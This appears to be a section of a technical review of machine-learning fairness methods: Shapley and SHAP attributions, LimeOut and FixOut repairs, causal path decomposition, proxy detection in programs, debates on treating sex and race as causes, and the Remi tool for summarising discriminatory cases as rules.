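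Daish and colleagues define S for several kinds of gap, including the difference in true positive rates (the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies). Their formula for equalized odds adds each group's true positive and true negative rates, then subtracts one group's total from the other's, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If one group has a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 60%, and the other has 60% and 80%, the formula gives zero even though the model violates equalized odds on both rates.

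Unlike Shapley shares, these contributions need not add up to the gap. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with at least two of three characteristics: part-time work, less than three years in the job, and a rented home. If all three apply to every woman and none to any man, the lender approves all the men and none of the women. When we shuffle working hours, every woman still has at least two of the characteristics and every man has at most one, so the gap stays at 100 points. Shuffling either of the other features also leaves the gap unchanged, so all three contributions are zero, whereas the Shapley method gives each feature a third of the gap.

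A large contribution shows that the measured gap depends on the feature's link with the rest of the record, but a small one may mean only that other features contain the same information. Daish and colleagues have not yet tested the calculation on a working model. They used simulated explanations in their user study and present the formula as a technique that could generate real ones.

### When the protected attribute has a low score

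A low attribution for sex does not guarantee that the model is fair to women. In the hiring program, ethnicity has an attribution of zero, but the program still produces discriminatory pairs.

Begley and colleagues showed that the same can happen in a trained network. They retrained their Adult Census model so that changing the sex in a record no longer affected its output. The attribution for sex fell to zero, and the model would pass any pair test that changed only that field. But the retrained model made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attribution shares of marital status and relationship rose, because the network now relied on these proxies for most of the information it had taken from sex. An engineer who looked only at the attribution for sex would have concluded the problem was gone.

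A substantial attribution to sex does not necessarily mean that sex is causing the gap, either. In another experiment, Begley and colleagues added a correction to the original network that nearly closed the gap. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the contributions of marital status and the other features. Sex still had a substantial attribution because the model was using it to equalise the groups. Whether this is acceptable depends on the kind of fairness one wants, because a model that uses sex this way can treat a person differently from their counterfactual.

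Correlated features create another difficulty. Suppose we look only at married people, for whom sex and the "husband" or "wife" field carry the same information. One model uses only sex, and another uses only the relationship field. They make identical predictions for every real person in the data. To calculate Shapley values, an explainer must fill in the features that have not yet joined, and it can do so in two ways:

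- It can draw them independently of the features already present. The first model's attribution then goes entirely to sex and the second's entirely to relationship. But some of the records used in the calculation will describe women who are husbands.
- It can draw them from people who match the features already present. All the records are then realistic, but sex and relationship get half each in both models, even though each model ignores one of them.

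Begley and colleagues use the independent version in their equations, though they call the matched version more natural. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, defines SHAP by the matched version. An auditor who reports that sex has a low attribution should therefore state which version they used. A low attribution may mean that the model relies on a proxy instead in the independent version, or that part of sex's attribution has gone to a proxy in the matched version.

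The choice of explainer can also change whether a model is judged unfair. Alves, Bhargava and colleagues trained four types of model on American mortgage records released under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They judged a model unfair if at least two features they had marked as sensitive were among its ten most important. All four models passed when LIME ranked the features, but three failed when the researchers extended the list to 15. The same team later replaced LIME with SHAP in *FixOut* (2020), and all four models failed with a list of ten.

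LIME and SHAP can also disagree in the opposite direction. On records of Taiwanese credit card customers, a bagging model, which combines many models trained on different samples of the data, failed with LIME and passed with SHAP. *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (Alves, Amblard and colleagues, 2021) suggests choosing the length of the list automatically, from the shape of the distribution of attributions. This replaces one arbitrary setting with another, because somebody still has to decide how large a change in shape should end the list.

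A developer who wants to hide discrimination can also make a model's attributions look harmless.

### Fair outputs and unfair reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model can satisfy the usual fairness criteria while reasoning unfairly. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. They call this "procedural bias". For an explanation to be fair, they require that the distribution of explanations not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same relevant features.

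Some invented numbers show why this could matter. Suppose both applicants start with 40 points and need 50.

| | Starting points | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 40 | +40 | −10 | 70 |
| Second applicant | 40 | +30 | −15 | 55 |

Both get the loan. If their debts doubled, their penalties would double too, leaving the first with 60 points and the second with 40, and only the first would be approved. The unequal reasoning did no harm at the original level of debt, but it shows where to find a discriminatory pair.

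The example also shows that the argument is convincing against group statistics and against a pair test that compares only final decisions on a limited set of records, but less so against a complete test of scores. LIME and SHAP calculate their attributions entirely from a model's outputs. If changing only the protected attribute never altered the score of any possible record, these explainers would give both applicants the same attributions, given the same baseline and apart from sampling error. Any difference in reasoning that they detect must therefore come from a difference in outputs on some record, even if only an artificial one that no customer would submit.

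According to Popoola and Sheppard, an explainer that only sends a model inputs and observes its outputs can't certify anything about the fairness of the model's reasoning. They sketch a proof that for any such explainer there is a fair model and an unfair one that would receive the same explanations. A model can therefore get a clean result and still be seriously unfair. They call the audit's result "a lower bound on procedural fairness, never a certificate". It may be clearer to call it a lower bound on *unfairness*, because an audit can reveal problems but can't show that it has found them all.

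They add a causal reason that applies even when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Each person in a dataset appears with only one value of the protected attribute, so working out how the explanation would have differed with another value takes the same causal assumptions as building a counterfactual. Data on the model's behaviour can't supply those assumptions, however much of it there is. They think inspecting the model's weights and training data gives stronger evidence but still requires the assumptions.

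The survey also warns that explanations may be less accurate for minorities, because LIME's linear fit can be poor where there are few records. This is plausible, but part of the evidence is miscited. Popoola and Sheppard cite Begley and colleagues for a finding that explanations of healthcare predictions were less reliable for minority patients. Begley's experiments used the Adult Census and COMPAS datasets, not healthcare data, and the paper is about dividing a fairness gap among features.

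### Removing the features that an explanation flags

If an explanation shows that a model relies on sex, the obvious repair is to delete sex from the data and train the model again. This can reduce accuracy, especially if several features have to go. LimeOut, the method of Bhargava and colleagues, tries to avoid the loss by averaging several models:

1. A person lists the sensitive features.
2. LIME explains a varied selection of records, and LimeOut combines the results into a list of the ten most important features.
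3. If at least two sensitive features are on the list, LimeOut trains one model without each of them and one model without any of them.
4. It averages the probabilities that these models predict.

For Adult Census, the researchers marked sex, race and marital status as sensitive, so LimeOut trained four models. For German Credit, they chose foreign-worker status, whether the customer had registered a telephone number, and a field combining sex and marital status. They included telephone registration because some people may withhold a number for privacy, which shows how much the method depends on the user's judgement. *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022), which applied LimeOut to demographic data, relied on a professional demographer to choose the sensitive features.

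Bhargava and colleagues report the following accuracies:

| Dataset and model | Original | Without any flagged feature | LimeOut average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census, logistic regression | 82.65% | 81.97% | 84.18% |
| Adult Census, random forest | 83.49% | 81.6% | 83.86% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.67% | 69% | 74.67% |

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. In the Adult Census version, the LIME contribution of sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48, and race and marital status dropped out of the top ten features.

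The choice of features may explain little of the gain in accuracy. Averaging several models often improves predictions anyway, and Bhargava and colleagues did not compare LimeOut with an average of models that all lacked the sensitive features. When Alves, Bhargava and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with a somewhat different set-up, the accuracy of logistic regression on Adult Census rose only from 84.5% to 84.9%. They tested four types of model on five datasets and considered all the differences in accuracy negligible. These results still support the more modest claim that the repair barely reduces accuracy.

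But averaging also restores some of the reliance on the flagged features. With three flagged features, sex is missing from the model that drops sex and from the one that drops all three, but the other two models still use it. If changing a person's sex moves each of those two predictions by 0.2, it moves the average by 0.1, which is enough to reverse a decision near the cut-off. With n flagged features, n − 1 of the n + 1 models still use any given one, so with ten features, 9 of the 11 models do.

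Alves, Amblard and colleagues noticed this weakness when they applied the method to text. They wanted a hate-speech classifier to rely less on three racial slurs, which fell from 7th, 12th and 14th in importance to 55th, 29th and 30th. The method worked less well with a longer list of words, but it improved when they removed words in groups, which needs fewer models.

FixOut generalises LimeOut to other explainers and replaces the simple average with a weighted one. It scales the contribution of each flagged feature to a number cₜ between 0 and 1, then gives the models these weights:

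Model without feature t: cₜ / (1 + Σc)

Model without any flagged feature: 1 / (1 + Σc)

If two flagged features have scaled contributions of 0.6 and 0.4, the models that drop only one of them get weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the model that drops both gets 0.5. The model that drops every flagged feature always has at least as much weight as any other, so FixOut usually keeps less of the original model's reliance on those features than a simple average would.

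Alves and colleagues tested FixOut with SHAP on the same five datasets, repeating each experiment 30 times, and accuracy again stayed level or rose slightly. On Adult Census, they examined a model built by AdaBoost, which combines many simple models trained in sequence. The contribution of marital status shrank from −2.57 to −0.16, but the contribution of relationship went from 1.15 to −2.49 and became the largest in magnitude. The relationship values "husband" and "wife" reveal both marital status and sex, so the new model had largely replaced a flagged feature with its proxy.

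The results on group measures are similar. On Adult Census, FixOut changed most of these measures little, and for logistic regression it widened the gap in true positive rates by marital status. It did better on German Credit, where it brought approval rates and true positive rates closer together, although the gap in false positive rates tended to reverse direction. Alves and colleagues did not count discriminatory pairs, so their results don't show how many individuals the repair helped.

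Bhargava and colleagues write that LimeOut also removes features correlated with the sensitive ones, since these can act as proxies. But in their Adult Census experiment, the relationship feature stayed in the data, and its contribution rose from 0.22 to 0.41 in the repaired random forest. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) describes a similar repair, in which the researchers dropped marital status and retrained the model. Bias fell to about 0.10, but performance also fell, and the shares of the remaining features rose slightly. The researchers warn that this approach may fail when other features can stand in for the one removed, and suggest adjusting the model's scores directly instead.

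## Separating direct, indirect and proxy discrimination

Feature attribution traced the refusal in the hiring program to college rank, but it did not trace college rank back to ethnicity. An engineer needs a *causal graph* to do that, which is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

Each variable that has causes in the graph also has an equation. For college rank, it is

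rank = u + 5G

where G is 1 for members of the ethnic group and 0 for everyone else, and u stands for everything else that affects the person's rank. Arrows run from ethnicity to rank, from rank to the decision, and from experience to the decision.

A protected attribute and a decision can be connected in three ways:

- A *direct path* is a single arrow from the attribute to the decision.
- An *indirect path* passes through at least one other variable, called a mediator. College rank is a mediator.
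- A *spurious path* exists where the attribute and the decision share a cause. The two are then correlated even if the attribute has no effect on the decision.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used causal graphs to define fairness to an individual. A predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if a person with protected attribute a and other features x would have had the same chance of each prediction y with any other value a′:

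P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | x, a)

The calculation has three steps, which we can follow for the refused applicant with a college rank of 21 and 13 years of experience:

1. Use the record to work out the background factors. Since 21 = u + 5, u must be 16.
2. Set the protected attribute to its other value, so G becomes 0.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The rank becomes 16, experience stays at 13, and the program hires.

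The program is therefore not counterfactually fair. This check is the pair test, but it uses equations to determine what "necessarily follows" from the protected attribute. Often a record doesn't determine the background factors exactly. In that case the first step gives a range of likely values, so the definition compares probabilities.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. In the hiring program, those variables are experience and u.

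Deleting the protected attribute can introduce unfairness, which *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) calls "induced discrimination". In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge them. A linear model that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, and what remains measures aggressiveness. Induced discrimination can arise even when the protected attribute does not cause the feature that replaces it.

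Counterfactual fairness is a strict requirement, because it normally rules out every effect of the attribute, whatever the path. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, and people without jobs default on loans more often. A lender that predicted every default perfectly would still violate the definition. The requirement keeps past prejudice from affecting new decisions, but a lender may object that it has to know who will repay. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes a more basic criticism of *Counterfactual fairness*, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) responds to it.

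Other researchers relaxed the requirement by restricting only some paths. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) describes two such proposals. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) object only to paths that no "resolving" mediator blocks, and Nabi and Shpitser (2018) limit the effect along paths considered problematic.

### Dividing a gap into three parts

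To decide which paths to allow, one would want to know how much each contributes. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide the gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. Their "causal explanation formula" is

TV₀₁ = SE₀₁ + IE₀₁ − DE₁₀

TV, the total variation, is the rate of favourable decisions in group 1 minus the rate in group 0. SE, IE and DE are the spurious, indirect and direct effects, the last two measured for members of group 1. DE₁₀ has a minus sign because it measures a change in the opposite direction, from group 1's attribute to group 0's.

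The formula also works for average scores. Suppose a company scores applicants for a job as a welder, A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and M is a feature that depends on sex:

score = 10 + 2A + 3M

M = 4 + A

We can get from the women's score to the men's in three steps:

| | A | M | Score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women as they are | 0 | 4 | 22 | |
| Men, had they been women | 0 | 4 | 22 | 0 (spurious) |
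| Men with A changed to 0 but their own M | 0 | 5 | 25 | 3 (indirect) |
| Men as they are | 1 | 5 | 27 | 2 (direct) |

The gap is 5 points, of which 2 are direct and 3 pass through M. In a linear model, we can also multiply the coefficients along each path and add the results: 2 + (1 × 3) = 5.

Whether the 3 points are discrimination depends on what M is. If M is the result of a welding test and the job requires that skill, the company can defend the 3 points as a difference in skill and should remove only the 2A. But if M is the number of years an applicant has played football, it has nothing to do with welding and works as a proxy for sex. All 5 points are then discriminatory, and removing only the 2A would leave women 3 points behind. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so people have to decide whether the path through M is justified.

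*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) makes the same distinction between proxies and "explaining variables", whose effects count as fair. A feature can also be partly a proxy and partly an explaining variable. For example, women may do worse on the welding test because workshops refused to train them, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an employer should correct for that.

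When the outcome is a decision instead of a score, the division between direct and indirect discrimination can depend on which group we start from. Suppose the company hires everyone with at least 26 points, so it hires the men, who have 27, and rejects the women, who have 22. If we change only A for a man, his score falls to 25 and he loses the job, so the whole gap is direct. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version of the formula that starts from group 0, the women. If we change only A for a woman, her score rises to 24, which is still too low. She gets the job only when M changes too, so the whole gap is indirect. Both versions are valid, and an auditor should state which one they used.

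Zhang and Bareinboim also give a hypothetical example in which a spurious effect accounts for an entire gap in hiring. A company hires only applicants with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers also tend to live near religious institutions. A rejected applicant sues for religious discrimination, and the company's records show that it hires believers at a much lower rate than non-believers. From 5,000 simulated records, the formula correctly attributed the whole gap to the spurious path through education, and none to religion itself or to where applicants lived.

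Whether this clears the company again depends on the standard used. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives one definition of fairness that requires all three effects to be absent and another that requires only the direct and indirect effects to be absent. The company meets only the second.

A gap near zero can be misleading too. In another simulation, the two groups received favourable decisions at almost the same rate. Changing either the protected attribute or the mediators alone would have lowered the chance of a favourable decision by about 80 percentage points, but the two changes together cancelled out.

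The formula can also help choose a repair. In a third example, the gap was 35.2 percentage points, of which 23.1 were spurious, 7.5 direct and 4.6 indirect. Removing the direct effect would have left a gap of 27.7 points, while removing the spurious effect would have left 12.1.

### Dividing a gap among individual paths

An indirect effect may combine several paths that need different remedies. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) divides a group gap among all the paths that connect the protected attribute to the prediction, including spurious ones. Its method, FACTS, searches the graph for these paths, then calculates Shapley values with the paths as the players. For each coalition of paths, the features respond to the person's real protected attribute along the paths in the coalition and to a value drawn at random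 from the population along the others.

Averaging over all the orders in which the paths can join avoids having to choose a starting group. In the welding example with a cut-off of 26, the direct path and the path through M each get half the gap.

Pan and colleagues applied FACTS to health records of 14,704 people, with a model that predicted whether each would survive for 15 years. The gap was the difference in predictions between white and non-white people. The method also measures what each path contributes to the model's accuracy:

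| Path from race to prediction | Contribution to gap | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Through poverty and food-programme eligibility | 0.0324 | 0.0039 |
| Through blood pressure | 0.0126 | 0.0009 |
| Through blood protein | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |
| Through poverty, then sedimentation rate (a blood test) | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |
| Through blood cell counts | −0.0082 | below 0.0001 |

One version of feature attribution gave poverty and food-programme eligibility a single share of 0.0355. FACTS splits this share into 0.0324 that reaches the prediction directly and 0.0031 that passes through the blood test.

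The two columns also suggest which paths to remove. Blood pressure adds more to the gap than blood protein does but less to accuracy, so removing its path would do more for equality at a lower cost. FACTS automates this choice by removing paths one at a time to minimise

−(total contribution to accuracy) + λ |total contribution to gap|

where a larger λ gives more weight to equality.

In simulations where the true contributions were known, FACTS was at least as accurate as an older method, path-specific effects. With a non-linear relationship and one type of model, FACTS had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the older method. On COMPAS, the contributions from FACTS missed the actual gap by 6% or 15%, depending on the model, compared with 59% or 66% for the older method.

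### Finding proxies inside the program

Counterfactual fairness and path decomposition both need a graph of the world outside the model. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) instead look for proxies among the components of the program itself, such as a single test in a decision tree. A component is a case of *proxy use* if its result is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

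They measure the association between the component's result X and the protected attribute Z by

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains after we know Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both. The measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It takes into account how well each predicts the other, because a one-way measure would flag nearly every model. With enough features, one can usually predict race from a whole record.

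To measure influence, let p₁ be the component, p₂ the rest of the program, and x and x′ two people drawn at random:

influence = P[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]

This is the chance that a person's decision changes when we replace the component's result for that person with its result for someone else.

A bank that hides its use of race shows why both measures are useful. Suppose half of its applicants live in white areas and half in black areas, and half of each group are keen to borrow. The bank approves the keen applicants from white areas and the reluctant ones from black areas, who will probably turn the loan down. Approval rates are equal, and changing only an applicant's race has no effect, because race is not an input. But the component that checks for a white area has an association of 1 with race. Its influence is ½, because replacing its result with that of a randomly chosen applicant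 changes the result half the time, and the decision changes whenever the result does.

If both measures exceed chosen thresholds, the algorithm returns the component and its place in the program as a *witness*, which an engineer can inspect. A person judges whether this use is acceptable. If it is not, the repair algorithm tries replacing the component, or an expression inside or beside it, with a constant. Among the replacements that bring one of the measures below its threshold, it keeps the one that loses the least accuracy. In the bank's program, it could replace the check with "yes", so that the program would apply the rule for white areas to every applicant.

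Datta and colleagues tried the method on three decision trees:

- They trained a tree on Adult Census without sex. The witness was the test at the top of the tree, which used the relationship field. The repair left this test in place and replaced a later one, on education, with a constant. This lowered the influence of the relationship test enough to pass.
- A second tree reproduced the promotion rules in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an American lawsuit over exams taken by 118 firefighters. The tree as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race. The parts for promotion to lieutenant and to captain had higher associations, 0.051 for one and 0.060 for the other.
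- They trained a third tree on 125 Japanese credit applications, again without sex. The whole tree had an association of 0.005 with sex, while its first test, for joblessness, had 0.020. They note that a lender might defend this test as a business necessity.

The first result shows that a repaired model can still contain the proxy, but with less influence. The other two datasets are small, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence.

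The method needs access to the program's code and had not been extended to deep neural networks. It can also miss many weak proxies whose combined effect is strong. A developer who wants to hide a proxy can rewrite the program so that no single component reveals it.

This last weakness is hard to avoid. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a program's behaviour can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once: direct use of the attribute must count, use of a perfect substitute must count, adding an unused input must make no difference, and inputs unrelated to the attribute must never count. They therefore made their definition depend on how the program is written, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different verdicts.

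### Uncertain graphs and unmeasured causes

Causal methods are reliable only if their causal graphs are correct. In the religious discrimination case, the company's defence assumes that education makes people less religious. If religious belief instead led people to leave education early, the same records would be evidence that religion affects hiring indirectly, through education, and the applicant would have a stronger case.

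The direction of an arrow often can't be determined from data alone. Pan and colleagues took their graphs for Adult Census and the health records from earlier research. For COMPAS, they inferred a graph with an algorithm, then used their knowledge of the subject to correct some of its arrows. When an arrow's direction is unknown, FACTS can combine the features into a group, as it did with poverty and food-programme eligibility. This avoids guessing the direction but gives a less detailed explanation.

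An unmeasured cause can distort every part of the result. Suppose half of the difference in M between male and female welders comes from where they grew up, which is correlated with sex in the sample but not caused by it. The true division of the 5 points is then 2 direct, 1.5 indirect and 1.5 spurious. An analyst without data on where the welders grew up would report 2, 3 and 0. Those figures also add up to 5, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. The estimate of the direct effect is more reliable here because we know the formula for the score. If a recruiter had based the decisions partly on unrecorded interviews, any difference between men's and women's interviews could appear as a direct effect of sex.

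Zhang and Bareinboim extend their method to graphs with unmeasured causes, but the extended version generally needs data from specially designed experiments. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) acknowledges that its assumed graph is a limitation and suggests calculating a range for each effect instead of a single value. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that the finer a causal measure is, the less likely it can be calculated from observational data alone.

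### Whether sex and race can be treated as causes

Some philosophers and legal scholars think the problem would remain even with perfect data. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a standard example in causal research. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

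A causal graph of this case has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a path between them through choice of department. Separating the two paths requires *modularity*, the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex because many of its supposed effects, such as the expectation that men study mathematics, are part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, they argue, belief in the resurrection is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it, and "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing if every Catholic gave up the religion's beliefs and practices.

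They also ask why discrimination by sex is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational, but earlobes have no wider social significance. If we remove the social patterns from sex to isolate its direct effect, what remains has as little social significance as earlobes, and we lose the reason for objecting. They propose diagramming what makes up a social category before debating which treatment of it is fair. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already rejected measuring discrimination as a "treatment effect of race".

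Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many tests of discrimination don't change anyone's race. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs with names associated with either black or white applicants, and the names affected how many employers called back. They changed a signal of race, and the result was informative because employers take the signal to indicate race. Weinberger compares this with art. The value of an authentic painting is a social construction, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but we can test whether authenticity affects the price by changing what buyers are told.

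This is a good defence of testing the direct path, because changing the sex field in a record is much like changing the name on a CV and shows how the model responds to that signal. The defence is weaker for testing indirect effects, which requires us to say what a person's education or work history would have been if they had been of another sex or race. Weinberger concentrates on cases where somebody detects a person's race, and regards discrimination through proxies as more complicated. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, have since extended the dispute to the effects of perceived race.

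Weinberger also accepts that the objection succeeds in some cases. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests discrimination by sex. If he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have lost his job, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation only. We can't decide which comparison to use by learning more about the man. The choice depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex, and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

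## Summarising many unfair cases as rules

Feature attribution and causal graphs explain a single pair or a gap between groups. An engineer whose search has produced thousands of discriminatory cases also needs a short description of the people affected. For example, an employer could use "applicants with 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges ranked 15 to 17" to decide which past refusals to review.

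In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash and colleagues present Remi, a tool that produces such descriptions. The idea comes from program verification, where researchers train decision trees to find conditions that hold however many times a loop runs. If one program state satisfies the condition, a later state must too, so those trees learn from one-way constraints. Remi uses two-way constraints, because fairness requires that if either member of a pair gets the job, the other does too.

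### From pairs to rules

Remi works in four steps:

1. It runs the model on each record and its counterfactual, and labels the pair fair or unfair.
2. It arranges the pairs in a table.
3. It trains a decision tree to predict the label from the features.
4. It makes a rule from each leaf (the end of a path through the tree) where unfair pairs predominate, by joining all the tests on the path to that leaf.

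At each step the tree chooses the test that best separates fair pairs from unfair ones. One common measure of how mixed a group still is, cross-entropy, is

H = −p₊ log p₊ − p₋ log p₋

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of fair and unfair pairs. It is zero when all the pairs have the same label and highest when half are fair and half unfair.

Akash and colleagues tried three ways of arranging the table. In one pair of applicants, the one from outside the ethnic group has a college rank of 16 and 13 years of experience, and the counterpart inside the group has a college rank of 21.

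| Arrangement | What the tree receives |
|---|---|
| Original only | outside, 16, 13: unfair |
| Both as rows | outside, 16, 13: unfair |
| | inside, 21, 13: unfair |
| Both in one row | outside, 16, 13, inside, 21, 0: unfair |

In the last arrangement, the zero replaces the counterpart's experience, which is the same as the applicant's and would add nothing.

On the hiring program, the two-row arrangement found 96% of the discriminatory cases and needed a deeper tree than the original-only arrangement, which found 99%. The two-row arrangement located more cases in total (4,330 compared with 2,234) because it counts both members of every pair, so it had 4,500 cases to find instead of 2,250. The one-row arrangement did about as well as the original-only one, and on two other hiring programs it needed much simpler trees. However, its rules may refer to the counterpart's features, so anyone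 applying such a rule to a new applicant has to build the counterfactual first.

For neural networks, Akash and colleagues use the original-only arrangement because it keeps counterfactuals that may be impossible out of the table. This only partly helps, because the label still depends on how the model treated the counterfactual.

### Measuring a rule

Two figures describe how good a rule is:

confidence = discriminatory cases matching the rule / all cases matching the rule

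coverage = discriminatory cases matching the rule / all known discriminatory cases

Neither coverage nor confidence is enough by itself. In the hiring data, a rule that matches every applicant has 100% coverage but only 7.5% confidence, while a rule that matches a single discriminatory pair has 100% confidence and almost no coverage. Plain accuracy is even less helpful, because a tree that labels every pair in this data as fair is right 92% of the time but finds no discrimination.

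Coverage counts only the cases that the search found, so a person who matches no rule may still suffer discrimination. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) instead tries to prove that a model is fair to particular classes of people. It suggests using such proofs to direct testing towards the parts of the input space that they don't cover.

Akash and colleagues calculate both figures from the table they use to train the tree, so the figures could be better than they would be for new applicants. An earlier tool, *FairTest* (2015), guards against this by splitting the data in two. It grows a tree on one part, choosing the splits that give the strongest association between a protected attribute and the output, and checks the resulting groups on the other part. FairTest doesn't need counterfactuals, but an association within a group may have an innocent cause.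 Remi's label, in contrast, records that the model treated two versions of one person differently.

The type of tree also affects the result. Akash and colleagues compared nine learning algorithms and found that C4.5, CART and FIGS best combined accuracy with readable rules. Methods that combine many trees were fast but hard to read. OneR, which builds its rule from a single feature, found none of the 582 cases in one hiring program. In a program that scores defendants, it found more cases than any other method, but only about half of those it flagged were discriminatory.

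### Why the fair/unfair label helps

A more familiar way to explain a model with a tree is to train the tree to imitate the model's decisions. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura took this approach in *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024). Their tool, AFT, samples paths through such trees to generate test cases. In their experiments it was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, and the cases it found were 1.16 times as diverse.

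A tree trained to imitate a program can match nearly all of its predictions and still reproduce none of its discrimination. Suppose a program predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, and the defendant's sex changes the prediction for 206 out of 6,908 people. A tree that ignores sex can give all 206 the prediction that the program gives most of them. It then differs from the program on at most 103 people, so it imitates the program with at least 98.5% accuracy, but it treats men and women alike. When the number of leaves is limited, training will tend to use them for distinctions that affect more people. A tree trained on the fair/unfair label can't gain accuracy this way, because those 206 cases are the ones it has to separate from the rest.

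AFT fails differently on the hiring program. Its tree imitated the program with 100% accuracy, but AFT found no discriminatory cases, probably because it changed ethnicity without also changing rank, which never alters the program's decision. The tree would still reveal the discrimination if we ran it on Remi's pairs, where rank is adjusted too, because it would give the two members of a pair different decisions whenever the program does. Part of Remi's advantage here therefore comes from building better counterfactuals, not from the label.

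Akash and colleagues compared the tools on six small programs, PG1 to PG6, whose code they could read. Remi's figures are for the original-only arrangement and are rounded to whole cases.

| Program | Protected attribute | Known cases | Remi | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG1, the hiring program | ethnicity | 2,250 | 2,234 | 0 |
| PG2, recidivism rules | sex | 206 | 206 | 100 |
| PG3, another hiring program | ethnicity | 968 | 966 | 0 |
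| PG4, PG3 after a repair | ethnicity | 582 | 580 | 0 |
| PG5, recidivism score | age | 3,286 | 1,732 | 1,179 or 1,843 |
| PG6, recidivism score | age | 2,216 | 2,216 | 100 |

Akash and colleagues conclude that Remi did better on five of the six programs. The comparison disadvantages AFT in ways the table doesn't show. AFT normally repeats its cycle of training and testing, but the researchers stopped it after one round because Remi trains its tree only once. AFT also generates its own cases instead of working from the known ones. It found exactly 100 cases in every run on PG2 and PG6, which looks more like a limit on the number generated than a failure to find more. The researchers also write that AFT found nothing on PG2, but their tables show 100 cases there and none on PG3.

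PG5 is the exception. Akash and colleagues give two different totals for AFT, only one of which is higher than Remi's, but AFT's rules look better in other ways. Their average confidence was 90%, compared with 77% for Remi's. AFT's best rule had four conditions and covered 49% of the cases AFT had found, with 100% confidence. Remi's best rule covered 2% of the known cases, and its 50% confidence is hardly better than picking people at random, since 48% of all pairs in PG5 are discriminatory.

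PG5 decides partly by a random draw. If it makes a new draw for each member of a pair, the two can get different decisions by chance, which no rule based on their features could predict. Akash and colleagues still credit Remi with identifying people aged 21 as the age bracket that drives the discrimination, but the figures offer little support for that claim.

### Cutting a diagonal band into rectangles

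We can work out the right answer for the hiring program from its code, then compare Remi's rules with that answer. Let s be the applicant's college rank before any addition for ethnicity, and e the years of experience. We assume s is above 5, which excludes the top colleges.

Outside the group, the program hires if e − s > −5, which means s < e + 5.

Inside the group, the rank becomes s + 5. The program refuses if e − (s + 5) ≤ −5, which means s ≥ e.

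Ethnicity therefore decides the outcome when both conditions hold:

e ≤ s < e + 5

For applicants with 13 years of experience, the discriminatory region includes every rank from 13 up to, but not including, 18. Applicants whose s is below the region's range get the job whatever their ethnicity, and those whose s is above it never get it. On a graph of rank against experience, the region is a diagonal band.

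Remi needed 97 rules to describe this band, or 95 according to another passage of the paper, with an average of 10 to 12 conditions each. The best of them covers 301 of the 2,250 cases. In simplified form, it applies to people with

14.6 < rank ≤ 17.25 and 11.99 < experience ≤ 14.84

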